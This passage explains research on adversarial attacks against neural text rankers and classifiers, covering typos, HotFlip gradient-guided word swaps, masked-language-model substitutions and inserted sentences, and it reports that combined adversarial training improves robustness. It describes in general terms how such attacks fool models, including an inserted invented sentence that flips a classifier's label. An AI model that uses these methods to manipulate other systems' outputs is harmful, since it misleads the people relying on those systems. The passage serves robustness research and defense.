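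The attacks included typos, HotFlip's gradient-guided swaps, substitutes from a masked language model, and the insertion of an unrelated sentence or of the search query itself. When models were trained against one kind of attack and tested against the others, their resistance often didn't carry over. Models trained to resist word substitutions or perturbed vectors could still be fooled by inserted sentences.

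Tamber and colleagues got better results by combining the methods. In training, they perturbed the word vectors of every text and also gave each passage or answer a random typo-like edit, a HotFlip swap or an insertion. This could protect models better than training against only the attack in question, and it also improved their performance on ordinary texts. Adding paraphrases helped little, so the team left them out.

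These results may not carry over exactly to classifiers, which assign fixed categories instead of ranking. But the gap matters for classifiers too, because inserting text is one of the oldest attacks on them. Liang and colleagues made a classifier label a passage about an aircraft as one about a film by inserting an invented sentence about a film appearance, without replacing any words. None of the tests of A2T, SemRoDe or S-GBT included an attack like this.
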